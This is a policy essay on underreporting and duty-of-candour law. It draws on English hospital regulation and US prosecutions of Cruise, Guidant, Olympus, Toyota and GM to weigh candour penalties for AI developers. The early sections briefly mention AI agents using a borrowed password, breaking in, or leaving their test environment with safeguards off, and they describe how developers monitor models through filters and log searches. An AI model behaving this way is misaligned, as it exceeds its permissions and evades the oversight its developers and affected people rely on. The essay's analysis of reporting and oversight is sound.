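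AI models can now do much of the reading, which weakens the objection, but they can't make a company fix its test environment. A reporting system can also be useful without capturing every incident. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial on the study by Sari and colleagues, argues that the value of reporting depends on its purpose. Reports are a poor way to count incidents, but even one can be a useful warning, as OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face was for Anthropic.

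### How far this applies to AI developers

Recording an incident does not ensure that anyone reports it. Unlike hospitals, AI developers log their agents' actions automatically, so nobody has to remember an incident or write it down at the end of a shift, but this matters less than it seems. Sari and colleagues found most of their incidents by reading notes that English hospital staff had already written, and those notes had not led to reports.

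Developers have tools for turning records into alerts that hospitals lacked in 2004. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower programs that examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic searches of stored logs for patterns the filters miss. But they also point out that the signs of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, business customers and other companies that build on a model, so no single company sees all of them. They found no widely used system for recording near misses in AI.

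AI developers probably face almost the same problem of recognition as hospitals. Nurses stop reporting complications that they see every week, and engineers who watch agents work around obstacles all day could just as easily come to see an agent's use of a borrowed password as normal. Even when software flags an event, someone still has to decide whether it is reportable. The hospitals that failed to report two-thirds of their legally reportable events had already recorded those events.

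Lack of time is a weaker excuse for a company with lawyers and a compliance department than for a nurse with a full ward. Self-interest is a stronger motive for silence among developers, who may have a lot to lose by reporting an incident, than among clinicians, who have little to gain by hiding a drug's side effects. Deliberate silence could therefore account for a larger share of underreporting in AI than in hospitals, in which case a criminal penalty could deter more of it. The device study is the best available check on this, but its evidence is ambiguous because BD's late reports may have come from unread records rather than concealment.

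Automatic logs do make underreporting much easier to measure. An inspector could search the same logs as the developer, then use the fish-counting method to estimate how many incidents both had missed. If the developer found 60 incidents, the inspector found 40, and 30 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60 × 40 / 30, or 80. The two searches together found 70, so about ten would still be missing. With only three or four incidents, as in Anthropic's search for break-ins, the estimate would be too uncertain to be useful, but the method could work for less serious, more numerous incidents.

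The two searches would have to use different methods. If the developer and the inspector both used the same AI model to read the logs, they would tend to miss the same incidents, so their lists would match closely and the calculation would wrongly put the number of missed incidents near zero.

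## What the duty of candour did in English healthcare

Hospitals and care homes in England have a legal duty of candour towards their patients, introduced in 2014 and 2015. Breaking its central part is a crime, but the maximum fine is £2,500 and the regulator has rarely sought one. Many patients and families say providers still hide mistakes. This is weak evidence against criminal penalties for AI developers, because English hospitals have never faced a serious one for failing to tell a patient what went wrong.

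### Stafford Hospital

Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands were severely neglected, and some had no help to eat, drink or reach a toilet. A public body, Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, ran the hospital. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the trust made inaccurate statements about its death rate based on a report that did not exist, exaggerated its successes to the public, and failed to tell its regulator about serious concerns.

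Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired the public inquiry into the scandal. In slides about its findings, Francis (2013) quotes a solicitor who asked a consultant to change a report for the coroner. The solicitor wished to "avoid stressing possible failures on the part of the Trust", since the press and the family would hear the report read out at the inquest. The solicitor's stated aims were to spare the family distress and avoid bad publicity. In the quoted passage, the solicitor asks the consultant only to leave out a conclusion, not to write anything untrue.

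### Francis and Berwick on criminal liability

In his February 2013 report, Francis called for individuals to face prosecution. The Department of Health's *Introducing the Statutory Duty of Candour* (2014) summarises his proposals. A healthcare provider would have to tell a patient if it believed or suspected that treatment had caused death or serious injury, and clinicians would have to tell their employer. It would be a crime for a doctor, nurse, allied health professional or director to knowingly obstruct either duty, to give a patient information intended to mislead, or to make a dishonest statement to a regulator or a body that pays for care.

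All three crimes require knowledge, intent or dishonesty, so a surgeon who made an honest mistake and admitted it would not be guilty of any of them. Francis also wanted to make disclosure safer. Under his scheme, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan, telling a patient what happened would not in itself be evidence of civil or criminal liability, but a patient who was not told would be entitled to a remedy. The firm still worried that a criminal offence could leave staff caught between the duty to be candid and their own legal rights. One of its partners told HSJ, a health service trade journal, that the proposed duty was wide-ranging and would have a significant effect on corporate manslaughter.

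Six months later an advisory group led by Don Berwick, an American doctor who had run Medicare, was more cautious. The *Berwick Report* (2013) argues that patients gain far more from improving the skills of staff generally than from punishing a very few, and that criminal sanctions should be "extremely rare". It adds that a lack of sanctions was not the main problem at Mid Staffordshire, since regulators already had strong powers. The group wanted hospitals to tell patients about serious incidents, but it opposed an automatic duty to disclose every error and near miss. It expected such a duty to produce defensive record-keeping and bureaucracy that took time away from patients.

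Berwick's group asked for several criminal penalties, although it is sometimes remembered as opposing them. It wanted an offence of wilful or reckless neglect, another for healthcare organisations that withheld relevant information from a regulator, inspector or coroner, and penalties for leaders who deliberately withheld information or misled people. It therefore agreed with Francis that a chief executive who hides a scandal should be punished. Their main disagreement was over doctors and nurses, whom Francis, unlike Berwick, would have exposed to prosecution for obstructing candour.

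Many people shared the fear behind Berwick's caution. When the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care in England, consulted on the duty in 2013, some respondents thought that people would be less open about near misses and serious incidents, especially if individuals faced prosecution. Neither side had much evidence from a comparable law, so they were largely arguing about how clinicians would behave if they were frightened.

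Ministers put the duty of candour on organisations, left individual clinicians to their professional regulators, and decided against any candour offence for individuals. Parliament created an offence of giving false or misleading information, and Digital Health reported that it would also apply to senior managers. In 2015 Parliament also made wilful neglect a crime. It did not enact the general offence of withholding information that Berwick had proposed, although the CQC could already prosecute a provider that ignored a formal request for information.

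The government also considered making a trust that had not been candid pay some of the patient's compensation from its own budget, which would have been a much stronger financial incentive. Normally a national scheme pays the compensation and charges trusts a yearly contribution. The penalty would have risen with the harm, but the final regulations did not include it.

### How Regulation 20 works

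The duty is in Regulation 20 of a set of rules that every provider registered with the Care Quality Commission must follow. It took effect for NHS trusts in November 2014 and for other providers, including care homes and private hospitals, in April 2015. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Duty of candour review* (2024) sets out what a provider must do when, for example, a surgeon accidentally cuts a patient's bowel and she needs a second operation.

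1. Trigger: the hospital must be aware of a "notifiable safety incident". This is something unintended or unexpected that happened during care and that, in a healthcare professional's reasonable opinion, has caused or might cause death or at least moderate harm. An unplanned return to surgery normally counts as moderate harm.
2. Notice: as soon as reasonably practicable, someone from the hospital tells the patient in person. They must give a true account, to the best of the hospital's knowledge, of everything it knows so far, and explain what it will investigate next.
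3. Apology: the hospital says sorry. An apology does not in itself amount to an admission of negligence under English law.
4. Written follow-up: the hospital sends her a written account of the conversation, followed by the results of its enquiries. It also has to offer reasonable support, such as counselling or an interpreter.
5. Penalty: if the hospital does not give the notice properly, the CQC can prosecute without a prior warning. The maximum fine is £2,500.

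The offence covers only the second and third steps. A hospital that apologises promptly but never sends the results of its investigation has broken Regulation 20, but the CQC can't prosecute it for that. The CQC can impose conditions on the hospital or cancel its registration. Cancellation is a far heavier sanction than a fine, but the CQC could hardly use it against the only emergency department in a city. The CQC also can't compensate the patient.

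Ministers asked Norman Williams, president of the Royal College of Surgeons of England, and David Dalton, a hospital chief executive, whether the duty should cover only death and serious injury or also moderate harm. They recommended including moderate harm. In their review, which the College published, they also warned that a duty of candour needs a culture of candour, in which organisations use incident reports for learning "and not for criticism of individuals".

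Private hospitals and care homes have a different harm threshold from NHS trusts, defined by outcomes such as 28 days of impairment or a shorter life expectancy. An incident that "could result in" moderate harm later is notifiable in an NHS hospital, but elsewhere the incident must generally have already caused harm or require treatment to prevent it. Neither threshold covers a near miss that can no longer hurt the patient.

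### The false-information offence and the professional duty

Regulation 20 is easy to confuse with the criminal offence in sections 92 to 94 of the Care Act 2014, which applies to certain healthcare providers that supply or publish false or misleading information the law requires from them. The government's factsheet on *The Care Bill* gives inaccurate statements about death rates as an example of false information that lets dangerous care continue. The offence covers only specified types of information, mainly statistical returns and annual reports on quality, so it would generally not cover a misleading letter to a patient.

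The professional duty of candour binds individual doctors, nurses and dentists. Regulators such as the General Medical Council enforce it through their codes of conduct.

| | Regulation 20 | Care Act 2014, sections 92 to 94 | Professional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers registered with the CQC | Certain providers of NHS care, and senior managers who are personally at fault | Individual clinicians |
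| Who must get the truth | The patient or family | Whoever receives or reads the required information | The patient, employer and colleagues |
| Must prosecutors prove intent? | No, but the provider must be aware of the incident | No | Not a criminal matter |
| Defence | All reasonable steps and due diligence | All reasonable steps and due diligence | Depends on the facts of the case |
| Maximum penalty | £2,500 fine | Unlimited fine for a provider; two years in prison for an individual | Loss of the right to practise |

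For most hospital staff, the professional duty carries the heaviest penalty. A doctor who lies to a patient can lose her career, while the hospital that employs her faces a fine of £2,500. But a manager who has never been a clinician has no professional regulator. An ordinary hospital manager also commits no crime under Regulation 20, because the duty falls on the provider. The government began consulting on regulating NHS managers in November 2024.

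### Prosecutions and fixed penalties

The CQC first prosecuted a provider under Regulation 20 in 2020, almost six years after the duty began. A 91-year-old woman had died at Derriford Hospital in Plymouth in December 2017 after a camera examination perforated her oesophagus. University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust pleaded guilty to failing to tell her family what had happened and apologise within a reasonable time. The court fined it £1,600. It paid £12,565 in total, including £10,845 in costs and a £120 surcharge.

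In 2021 a court fined Spire Healthcare, a private hospital company, £5,000 for not telling four patients promptly about problems with their shoulder surgery. The Care Quality Commission can offer a fixed penalty of £1,250 instead of prosecuting. It fined Bradford Teaching Hospitals this amount in 2019 for a late apology to the family of a baby, and later that year issued Royal Cornwall Hospitals thirteen penalties totalling £16,250.

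These are the best-known cases, not a complete list. The fines and penalties total £24,100, excluding legal costs. In all four cases the provider disclosed late or not at all, and the CQC did not have to prove that anyone had lied.

A rough calculation shows how little this deters hospitals from staying silent. NHS hospitals record tens of thousands of incidents of moderate or worse harm each year. Suppose there are 50,000, and hospitals wrongly fail to tell the patient in only 1% of them. That would be 2,500 breaches in five years. Even if the CQC had penalised 50 of these, the chance of a penalty for each breach would have been 2%, and the average penalty per breach would have been 2% of £2,500, or £50.

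By contrast, if candour made a £100,000 negligence claim three percentage points more likely, its expected cost would be £3,000, which is more than the fine even if a breach were certain to be discovered. No hospital faces exactly this choice, because the national compensation scheme spreads such costs among trusts, but the fine still seems unlikely to make much difference to a hospital that considered only money. Bad publicity from a prosecution may matter more.

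The false-information offence carries much heavier penalties, but no conviction under it is well known, and it is unclear whether prosecutors have ever used it. An unused offence can still deter people if they believe prosecutors might enforce it, but that belief is hard to sustain after ten years without a prominent case.

### What patients and staff told the government

In April 2024 the government asked the public how well the duty was working. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) reports on 261 responses, which varied widely between groups of respondents. Overall, 40% thought the purpose of the duty was clear and well understood, 54% did not think staff knew and understood its requirements, and only 23% thought providers complied correctly after an incident.

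| Respondents | Number | Purpose is clear | Providers comply correctly | CQC enforces it adequately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and care professionals | 94 | 45% | 39% | 23% |
| Organisations | 54 | 45% | 31% | 16% |
| Individuals giving personal views | 34 | 35% | 16% | 13% |
| Patients and service users | 48 | 34% | 4% | 2% |
| Family members and carers | 31 | 35% | 0% | 3% |
| Everyone | 261 | 40% | 23% | 14% |

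(The department's own table gives 14% as the patients' figure for adequate enforcement, while its text says 2%. The other groups' answers are consistent with 14% only if it is the figure for everyone.)

These percentages can't show how often hospitals obey the duty. People chose whether to respond, and a family that had received a prompt and honest apology had little reason to. About 36% of professionals and organisations thought providers complied, against about 2% of patients and families, so the overall figure of 23% mostly reflects the larger number of replies from the first group. Many respondents also confused the statutory duty with the professional one. A separate inquiry into infected blood reported a serious lack of candour shortly before the main survey closed, which may have influenced some of the late answers.

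The comments are more useful than the percentages because they describe how the duty goes wrong. Staff disagreed about whether a known but unlikely complication was "unexpected", and about what counted as moderate harm. Some of the duty's definitions differed from those in the NHS incident reporting system. Only 21% of respondents thought that providers categorised incidents correctly, and a miscategorised incident may never trigger the duty. Hospital reporting systems also miss most harmful events, so providers probably never take the first step of Regulation 20 for many patients.

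Fear was common too. One professional wrote that some colleagues felt they were "declaring their own guilt" by completing the paperwork, and passed it around until after the deadline. Staff had been told that completing it was not an admission of guilt, but some evidently did not believe this. Several families suspected providers of worse motives than fear. One said that providers deny an incident until they have found out what evidence the family has.

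Some respondents who thought that hospitals followed the rules described compliance as box-ticking, with impersonal template letters. Such a letter can satisfy Regulation 20 while giving the family very little information.

The government has apparently not yet said what it will do about any of this. In Parallel Parliament's *Duty of Candour Review* (2025), a minister promised a final report once the government had responded to its consultation on NHS managers. It responded in July 2025, but there was no sign of the final report by early December 2026. Action against Medical Accidents, a patient safety charity, still says on its website that it is waiting for the outcome (AvMA's *Duty of candour*).

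### Longer-term research

McCarthy, Dawson and Martin (2020) used better data to examine whether the NHS had become more open. They compared trends in national staff and patient surveys before and after 2013, the year of the Francis report. Staff ratings of how fair and effective their incident reporting procedures were rose by 0.02 points a year on a five-point scale before 2013 and by 0.06 points a year afterwards. Emergency patients' ratings of the information they received also improved faster after 2013, but several other measures for hospital patients did not. In mental health services, the share of patients who felt listened to fell after 2013.

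The surveys are far larger than the call for evidence and did not depend on people having a grievance, so they are better evidence of whether attitudes changed. They are weak evidence of why, because the change in trend the researchers tested for came almost two years before Regulation 20, and the NHS introduced other reforms over the same period, including tougher inspections and staff whose job was to help colleagues raise concerns. The questions also measure openness in general, and a nurse can trust her hospital's reporting system without knowing whether anyone told the patient when something went wrong.

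Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2019) interviewed 51 people, 38 of them senior leaders in healthcare organisations, about the policies that followed the Francis report. The leaders found it challenging but feasible to introduce new procedures, and much harder to change the culture. Staff remembered what had happened to earlier whistleblowers, and the new legal requirement and closer monitoring had also made people anxious. This partly supports Berwick's worry, though interviews with leaders can't show how many clinicians kept quiet.

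### The ombudsman and the Countess of Chester

Investigators have found individual failures that surveys can't reveal. *Broken trust*, a 2023 report by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, examined 22 cases in which the ombudsman had found that a patient's death was probably avoidable. The ombudsman handles complaints that patients could not resolve with the NHS. In some of the 22 cases, the hospital had not followed the duty of candour, and the ombudsman asked the government to scrutinise this. Because the cases were chosen for having gone badly wrong, they can't show how common such breaches are.

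The most disturbing example is the Countess of Chester Hospital, where newborn deaths rose in 2015 and 2016. A jury later convicted a nurse, Lucy Letby, of murdering seven babies, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission is considering whether she should be allowed to appeal. The public inquiry led by Lady Justice Thirlwall examined the conduct of the hospital and its regulators, without re-examining the convictions. It covered 2015 to 2018, when Regulation 20 was already in force.

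The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) records the inquiry's conclusion that managers had repeatedly failed to give parents information they had a right to know, leaving them uninformed for years. The inquiry also criticised the CQC for not considering the data or asking the right questions. The organisation faced so much damage that a £2,500 fine was far too small to outweigh its reasons for silence, and the CQC, which might have fined it, had not noticed the problem.

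The inquiry recommended an individual duty of candour for NHS managers, which would fill part of the gap that ministers left in 2013. Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, thinks it should also have criticised the hospital's board. But he points out that the part-time directors who are supposed to challenge managers typically work three or four days a month and rely on them for information. At this hospital, one such director raised concerns, but the others accepted the executives' assurances.

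### Scotland and Wales

Scotland and Wales have similar duties, but neither has a specific crime for breaking them. The Scottish duty began in April 2018. A health professional who was not involved in the incident must decide whether the duty applies, which makes it harder for a surgeon to classify her own mistake as a known complication. Organisations must also publish annual reports stating how many incidents triggered the duty.

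In Wales, the duty has applied to NHS bodies since April 2023. It covers unintended or unexpected harm that is more than minimal, where care was or may have been a factor. The NHS body must contact the patient, then write within five working days. It must also report each year on how often the duty applied.

No published study has separated the effect of the criminal penalty from that of the rest of the English duty. Only England has a candour offence, but it is hard to isolate the offence's effect by comparing England with Scotland and Wales, because the three countries introduced their duties years apart, use different definitions and collect different data. The deadlines and annual counts in Scotland and Wales could also easily affect candour more than England's small fine does.

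A study could measure the effect of a large increase in the penalty by reviewing samples of patients' notes from before and after the change, looking for notifiable incidents and checking whether anyone told the family. The method is feasible, because reviewers have already used patients' notes to find unreported incidents, but nobody has increased the penalty.

### Whether the duty failed or nobody enforced it

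Bill Kirkup, who has led several inquiries into NHS failures, says the duty is "not working", according to PoliticsHome. On this view, people hide mistakes out of fear and loyalty to their institution, and a legal duty does little to change either. Events at the Countess of Chester Hospital support this view, as does the experience of senior leaders who found culture hard to change.

The other explanation is that the duty was never enforced seriously enough to show whether it could work. Respondents to the call for evidence said they had seen little or no sign of action by the CQC, and some asked for stricter consequences, including personal criminal liability for senior managers. The tiny fines and the long wait for a first prosecution are consistent with weak enforcement.

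Both explanations are probably right, but about different cases. A stronger penalty would do nothing for a patient whose doctor honestly thought her injury was a normal complication, and it might make a frightened doctor slower to sign the form. It could influence a chief executive who knows the facts and is deciding what to tell the family, and Francis and Berwick both wanted penalties for that situation. The English record provides very little evidence about such executives, because Regulation 20 does not make them personally liable.

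Staff ratings of incident reporting improved after 2014, which weakens the objection that any criminal duty of candour makes staff hide incidents. But the criminal penalty is only a small fine on the organisation, so the ratings can't show how clinicians, or engineers at an AI developer, would respond to the threat of prison.

### Applying the English experience to AI developers

The most useful part of Regulation 20 for AI is its timing rule. A hospital has to disclose what it knows straight away and report further findings later. A similar rule would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia everything it knew about the Medicare breach in its first email, without waiting to finish its investigation.

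A duty like Regulation 20 would also fill a gap in the American state laws on AI incidents, none of which requires a developer to tell the victim. But a developer may have only an internet address for the victim, whereas a hospital always knows who its patient is. Some AI incidents have no victim outside the developer, so developers would also have to tell a regulator.

Patients are also more likely than most victims of an AI incident to suspect that something went wrong. The woman who needed a second operation knows she had one and can ask for her records. Several victims of the 2026 AI incidents had noticed nothing, which suggests that a penalty of the same size would deter an AI developer less than it would deter a hospital.

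The CQC registers every provider, inspects them and can close them down. AI developers have no such inspector in Britain or America. Creating one would help only if it looked for undisclosed incidents, which the CQC seems rarely to have done. An AI regulator could compare a sample of a developer's logs with its notices to victims, which would take much less work than reading patients' notes by hand.

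Large fines are easier to justify against AI developers than against NHS trusts. A fine on a trust takes money from patient care, so courts have good reason to keep it low, and the trust's staff own no shares in it that would fall in value. A developer's shareholders can bear a heavy fine, but its executives may also gain much more from silence than a hospital manager would. A duty copied from Regulation 20, with its £2,500 maximum fine, would therefore be even weaker in AI than it has been in medicine. It would also have no professional duty to reinforce it, because engineers do not hold a licence that they could lose for helping to hide an incident.

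## Companies prosecuted for hiding or falsifying safety reports

The United States has punished dishonest safety reporting far more heavily than England, with criminal settlements of up to $1.2 billion. The cases show that some companies hide deadly problems even when lying about them is already a crime, but not how many others the law has deterred from lying.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect her underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

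Cruise had one day to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The form called for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the dragging out of its report, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Staff had also left it out when they described the crash to NHTSA by videoconference that morning. They had tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play.

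Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, so the regulator had the evidence before Cruise corrected its written report. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a civil settlement from September 2024, records that Cruise omitted the dragging again in its ten-day report and first described it on 3 November. NHTSA maintained that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both earlier reports.

Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Leaving something out is often lawful under section 1001, the general federal law against false statements, but Cruise was specifically asked on the form what happened after the crash. A form for AI incidents could likewise include questions about what an agent did after it left its test environment and which safeguards were off at the time.

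Cruise admitted the offence in November 2024 and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. In such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to certain terms, in this case for three years. NHTSA had already imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, but noted that the employees responsible no longer worked at Cruise.

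Cruise lost more than $2.5 billion in 2023, so the fine equalled less than two hours of its losses. Other consequences were much worse. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that California withdrew Cruise's permit and the company temporarily stopped operating. Claims Journal (2024) adds that the chief executive resigned, and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut a quarter of its staff. Some of this would probably have happened after such a serious crash even if Cruise had described it fully.

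### EndoVascular Technologies and Guidant

Medical device makers have faced criminal charges for failing to file required reports since at least 2003. Under American law, a device is "misbranded" if its manufacturer has not filed the required reports about it, and selling a misbranded device is a crime. Prosecutors must prove intent for a felony but not for a misdemeanour.

EndoVascular Technologies, a Californian subsidiary of Guidant, made a device for repairing a swollen aorta, the body's main artery. The device's delivery system could get stuck inside the patient. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) reported that the company had filed 172 incident reports in about a year and a half and failed to file another 2,628, including reports of 12 deaths, so it had reported only 6% of the incidents it should have.

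This company knew about every malfunction, whereas hospital staff often fail to report harm because they don't notice it. A company sales representative attended each operation as a condition of approval, and officials received regular counts of the failures. When an inspector asked in July 2000 for all complaints about one type of malfunction, the company handed over a list of 55, although it had received hundreds.

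Seven employees exposed the concealment by writing anonymously to the FDA that October. According to *Engineering Ethics*, they had first tried to raise the problems through the company's normal channels. Senator Edward Kennedy's office also sent the FDA an inquiry. After an internal investigation confirmed some of the allegations, the company told the FDA in March 2001 about most of the missing reports and suspended sales.

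EndoVascular pleaded guilty to ten felonies on 12 June 2003. It paid $92.4 million, made up of a $32.5 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeited profits and $49 million to settle civil claims. The government's announcement named no individual defendants. About a week later Guidant discontinued the product but said the settlement and possible lawsuits would have no material effect on its operations, according to BioWorld.

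Two months after that guilty plea, Guidant itself lied to the FDA about a different device. In 2002 it had found that one of its implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, could short-circuit and stop working. It corrected the design that November. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*, Guidant told the FDA in August 2003 that the changes did not affect safety or effectiveness.

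In 2004 Guidant found a similar fault in two other models. After a patient in Spain died, it sent doctors a safety correction labelled "Product Update" and failed to tell the FDA within the required ten days. It let hundreds of the faulty devices be implanted after deciding they were too dangerous to ship from the factory.

The problem became public after a 21-year-old student with a Guidant defibrillator died in March 2005 and his doctors went to *The New York Times*. Guidant issued safety advisories that June. By then it had known some of the information for ten months, and three patients had died, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

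Guidant pleaded guilty in 2010 to two misdemeanours, making a false statement and failing to report the correction. The judge, Donovan Frank, at first rejected the deal, partly because it did not put the company on probation, as MPR News' *Judge adds probation to $296M fine in Guidant device plea deal* (2011) reports. In January 2011 he approved the $296 million payment and added three years of probation, with unannounced inspections of the company's records. Boston Scientific had bought Guidant in 2006, so much of the cost fell on shareholders who had not owned Guidant when it lied. Prosecutors charged no Guidant executives.

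### Olympus and the executives who pleaded guilty

The Japanese company Olympus makes duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat and must clean between patients. In 2012, about 30 patients at three European hospitals caught infections linked to one model. Olympus filed initial reports on two of the outbreaks but not the required updates, and it filed no report on the third. That summer it received an independent expert's report warning that bacteria could survive in crevices at the tip.

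Olympus didn't warn American hospitals until 2015, after outbreaks in Seattle, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Olympus settles federal scope investigation for $85M*. The criminal case followed a long investigation of duodenoscopes that began in 2013 and focused on every manufacturer's cleaning instructions, according to FDLI's *Lessons from Recent Medical Device Criminal* (2020).

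In December 2018 Olympus pleaded guilty to three counts of distributing misbranded devices and agreed to pay $85 million. It had made about $33 million in gross profit from scopes sold in America while the reports were missing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes*. Based on those two sums alone, Olympus would have expected to profit from selling the scopes without filing the reports unless the chance of punishment was above about 39%.

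Hisao Yabe, the executive responsible for the reports, also pleaded guilty and faced up to a year in prison. He admitted that he knew Olympus had to file an update on the largest outbreak and that he was involved in its failure to do so.

Prosecutors have charged individuals in several other device cases. In March 2026 Sanja Ilic, the former chief regulatory officer of the Californian company ExThera, agreed to plead guilty to concealing patient deaths from the FDA. ExThera's blood filter had been used on cancer patients at a clinic in Antigua, and Ilic knew at least two of them had died. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former ExThera Medical Corporation Executive Admits to Concealing Patient Deaths from FDA*, she understood that reporting the deaths could attract the FDA's attention and drive away partners in a clinical trial. ExThera had just secured $10 million and hoped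 for much more. It filed several of the missing reports only after it had dismissed her and the press had covered the device.

Three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics, including its chief executive, pleaded guilty after hiding a fault that made its blood tests understate lead levels in thousands of children and other patients (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Plead Guilty to False Statements*). Device makers usually have a named person in charge of reports to the FDA, which makes it easier to prove who knew what. An AI law could create the same kind of role.

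### Toyota and General Motors

Toyota hid two faults that could make its cars accelerate unexpectedly. The first was a floor mat that could trap the accelerator pedal. In 2007 Toyota found that the design of several models made this more likely, but it did not tell NHTSA. It negotiated a recall that covered 55,000 mats but no cars, and employees congratulated themselves on avoiding more than $100 million in costs.

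In August 2009 a trapped pedal in a Lexus, one of Toyota's brands, caused a crash near San Diego that killed a family of four. Toyota recalled eight models and assured the public that it had "addressed the root cause". Its engineers had rated the Corolla, which was not among the eight, worst for the same fault.

Toyota also knew by then that some pedals could stick even when no floor mat was trapping them. It had ordered a new pedal design for its American cars, but cancelled the order in October 2009 so that NHTSA would not find out about the fault. Managers told staff to pass on the cancellation orally and put nothing in writing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*. When Toyota recalled the pedals in early 2010, it gave NHTSA and Congress a false timeline that made its response look prompt.

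In March 2014 Toyota admitted misleading its customers and paid $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud, a general offence of using electronic communications to deceive people for money. They charged no individuals, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Toyota Gets Prosecution Deferred, No Corporate Crime Plea, No Individuals Charges* notes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had separately imposed more than $66 million in civil penalties.

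For three years, the U.S. Department of Justice's agreement with Toyota, *Toyota Motor Corporation* (2014), required more candour from the company than ordinary law did. Prosecutors could revive the case if Toyota knowingly gave NHTSA "false, incomplete or misleading" information, so an omission could be enough. The agreement also appointed an independent monitor to check that Toyota's public safety statements were accurate and that news of accidents reached its engineers and safety executives.

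General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving and disable the front airbags. Its engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch moved too easily. GM later rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. By spring 2012, some of its engineers, supervisors and lawyers knew that the switch could stop airbags from inflating and that people had died in crashes where this might have happened.

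GM was supposed to report a safety defect within five working days but took about 20 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. The staff responsible delayed the recall because they wanted to have a full account of the problem ready first. OpenAI gave a milder version of this explanation for its delay over the Medicare breach, although it had no known legal deadline and nobody had died.

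GM began its recall in February 2014, after a lawyer for the family of a woman killed in one of the cars uncovered a secret change to the ignition switch. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by the time of the criminal settlement in September 2015. *(Still) "Unsafe at Any Speed"* (Steinzor, 2015) reports that the administrator of GM's own compensation fund had already accepted 104 deaths by May 2015.

GM paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement over charges of wire fraud and a scheme to conceal material facts from NHTSA. The prosecutor, Preet Bharara, did not rule out charging employees when he announced the deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *GM to pay $900M over switch charges* (2015), but none were charged.

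Steinzor argues that carmakers treat even billions of dollars in penalties and damages as a routine cost, and that executives would put safety first only if they were threatened personally. David Uhlmann, a former federal prosecutor quoted by Common Dreams (2015), thought the government had no excuse for agreeing to drop the GM case. The government defended the agreement by saying that GM had investigated itself quickly and volunteered what it found, including some legally privileged documents. Such leniency may help prosecutors learn what happened, but GM received it only after the concealment had failed.

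### The TREAD Act

The United States already had a criminal law against carmakers hiding deadly defects when Toyota and GM misled NHTSA. Congress created it in the TREAD Act of 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers killed many people. The Act also requires manufacturers to send NHTSA "early warning" data, such as consumer complaints, warranty claims and the results of foreign recalls, as the Center for Progressive Reform describes. The Act threatens prison to get defects disclosed, but does not punish companies for designing unsafe cars. FindLaw reports that consumer groups considered this too weak.

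The offence carries up to 15 years in prison. Under the U.S. Code's *Criminal Penalties*, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

- The person broke section 1001 in connection with a report the law required.
- They specifically intended to mislead the Transportation Secretary about a safety defect.
- The defect had already killed or seriously injured someone.

The Justice Department also can't bring a case unless the Transportation Secretary asks for one.

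A safe harbour protects people who correct a false or missing report, provided they did not know, when they broke the law, that doing so would lead to a fatal or serious accident. NHTSA first chose a deadline of 21 days for corrections, then extended it to 30 at the industry's request. One trade association wanted the period to start when somebody discovered the error, but NHTSA refused because the offence covers only deliberate acts, which means the offender has known about the violation from the start (Federal Register, 2001).

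That reasoning makes sense for one guilty person but less sense for a company. If an engineer files a false report and his managers discover it six weeks later, the safe harbour has already expired. The safe harbour also protects people only from the TREAD Act's penalty, so somebody who owns up on day 29 could in theory still face five years in prison under section 1001.

Cruise corrected its first report 31 days after filing it, one day past the 30-day limit. Its second report was within the limit. The timing did not matter in practice, because prosecutors charged Cruise with a different offence.

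There is no publicly known prosecution under the TREAD Act's criminal provision. NHTSA wrote in 2001 that it did not expect the provision "to be invoked often". Prosecutors charged Toyota, GM and Cruise under other laws, probably because those laws were easier to use. Wire fraud, for example, carries up to 20 years in prison and requires neither a death nor the Transportation Secretary's permission. An AI candour offence with as many conditions as the TREAD Act's could also go unused.

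The reporting rules did not ensure complete reports. Brownstone Law's *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability Documentation* discusses Honda's failure to tell NHTSA about 1,729 claims of deaths and injuries between 2003 and 2014. Honda blamed data-entry mistakes, faulty computer coding and an overly narrow reading of what it had to report. It also said that an employee had noticed discrepancies in 2011 but that the company did not investigate fully until 2014.

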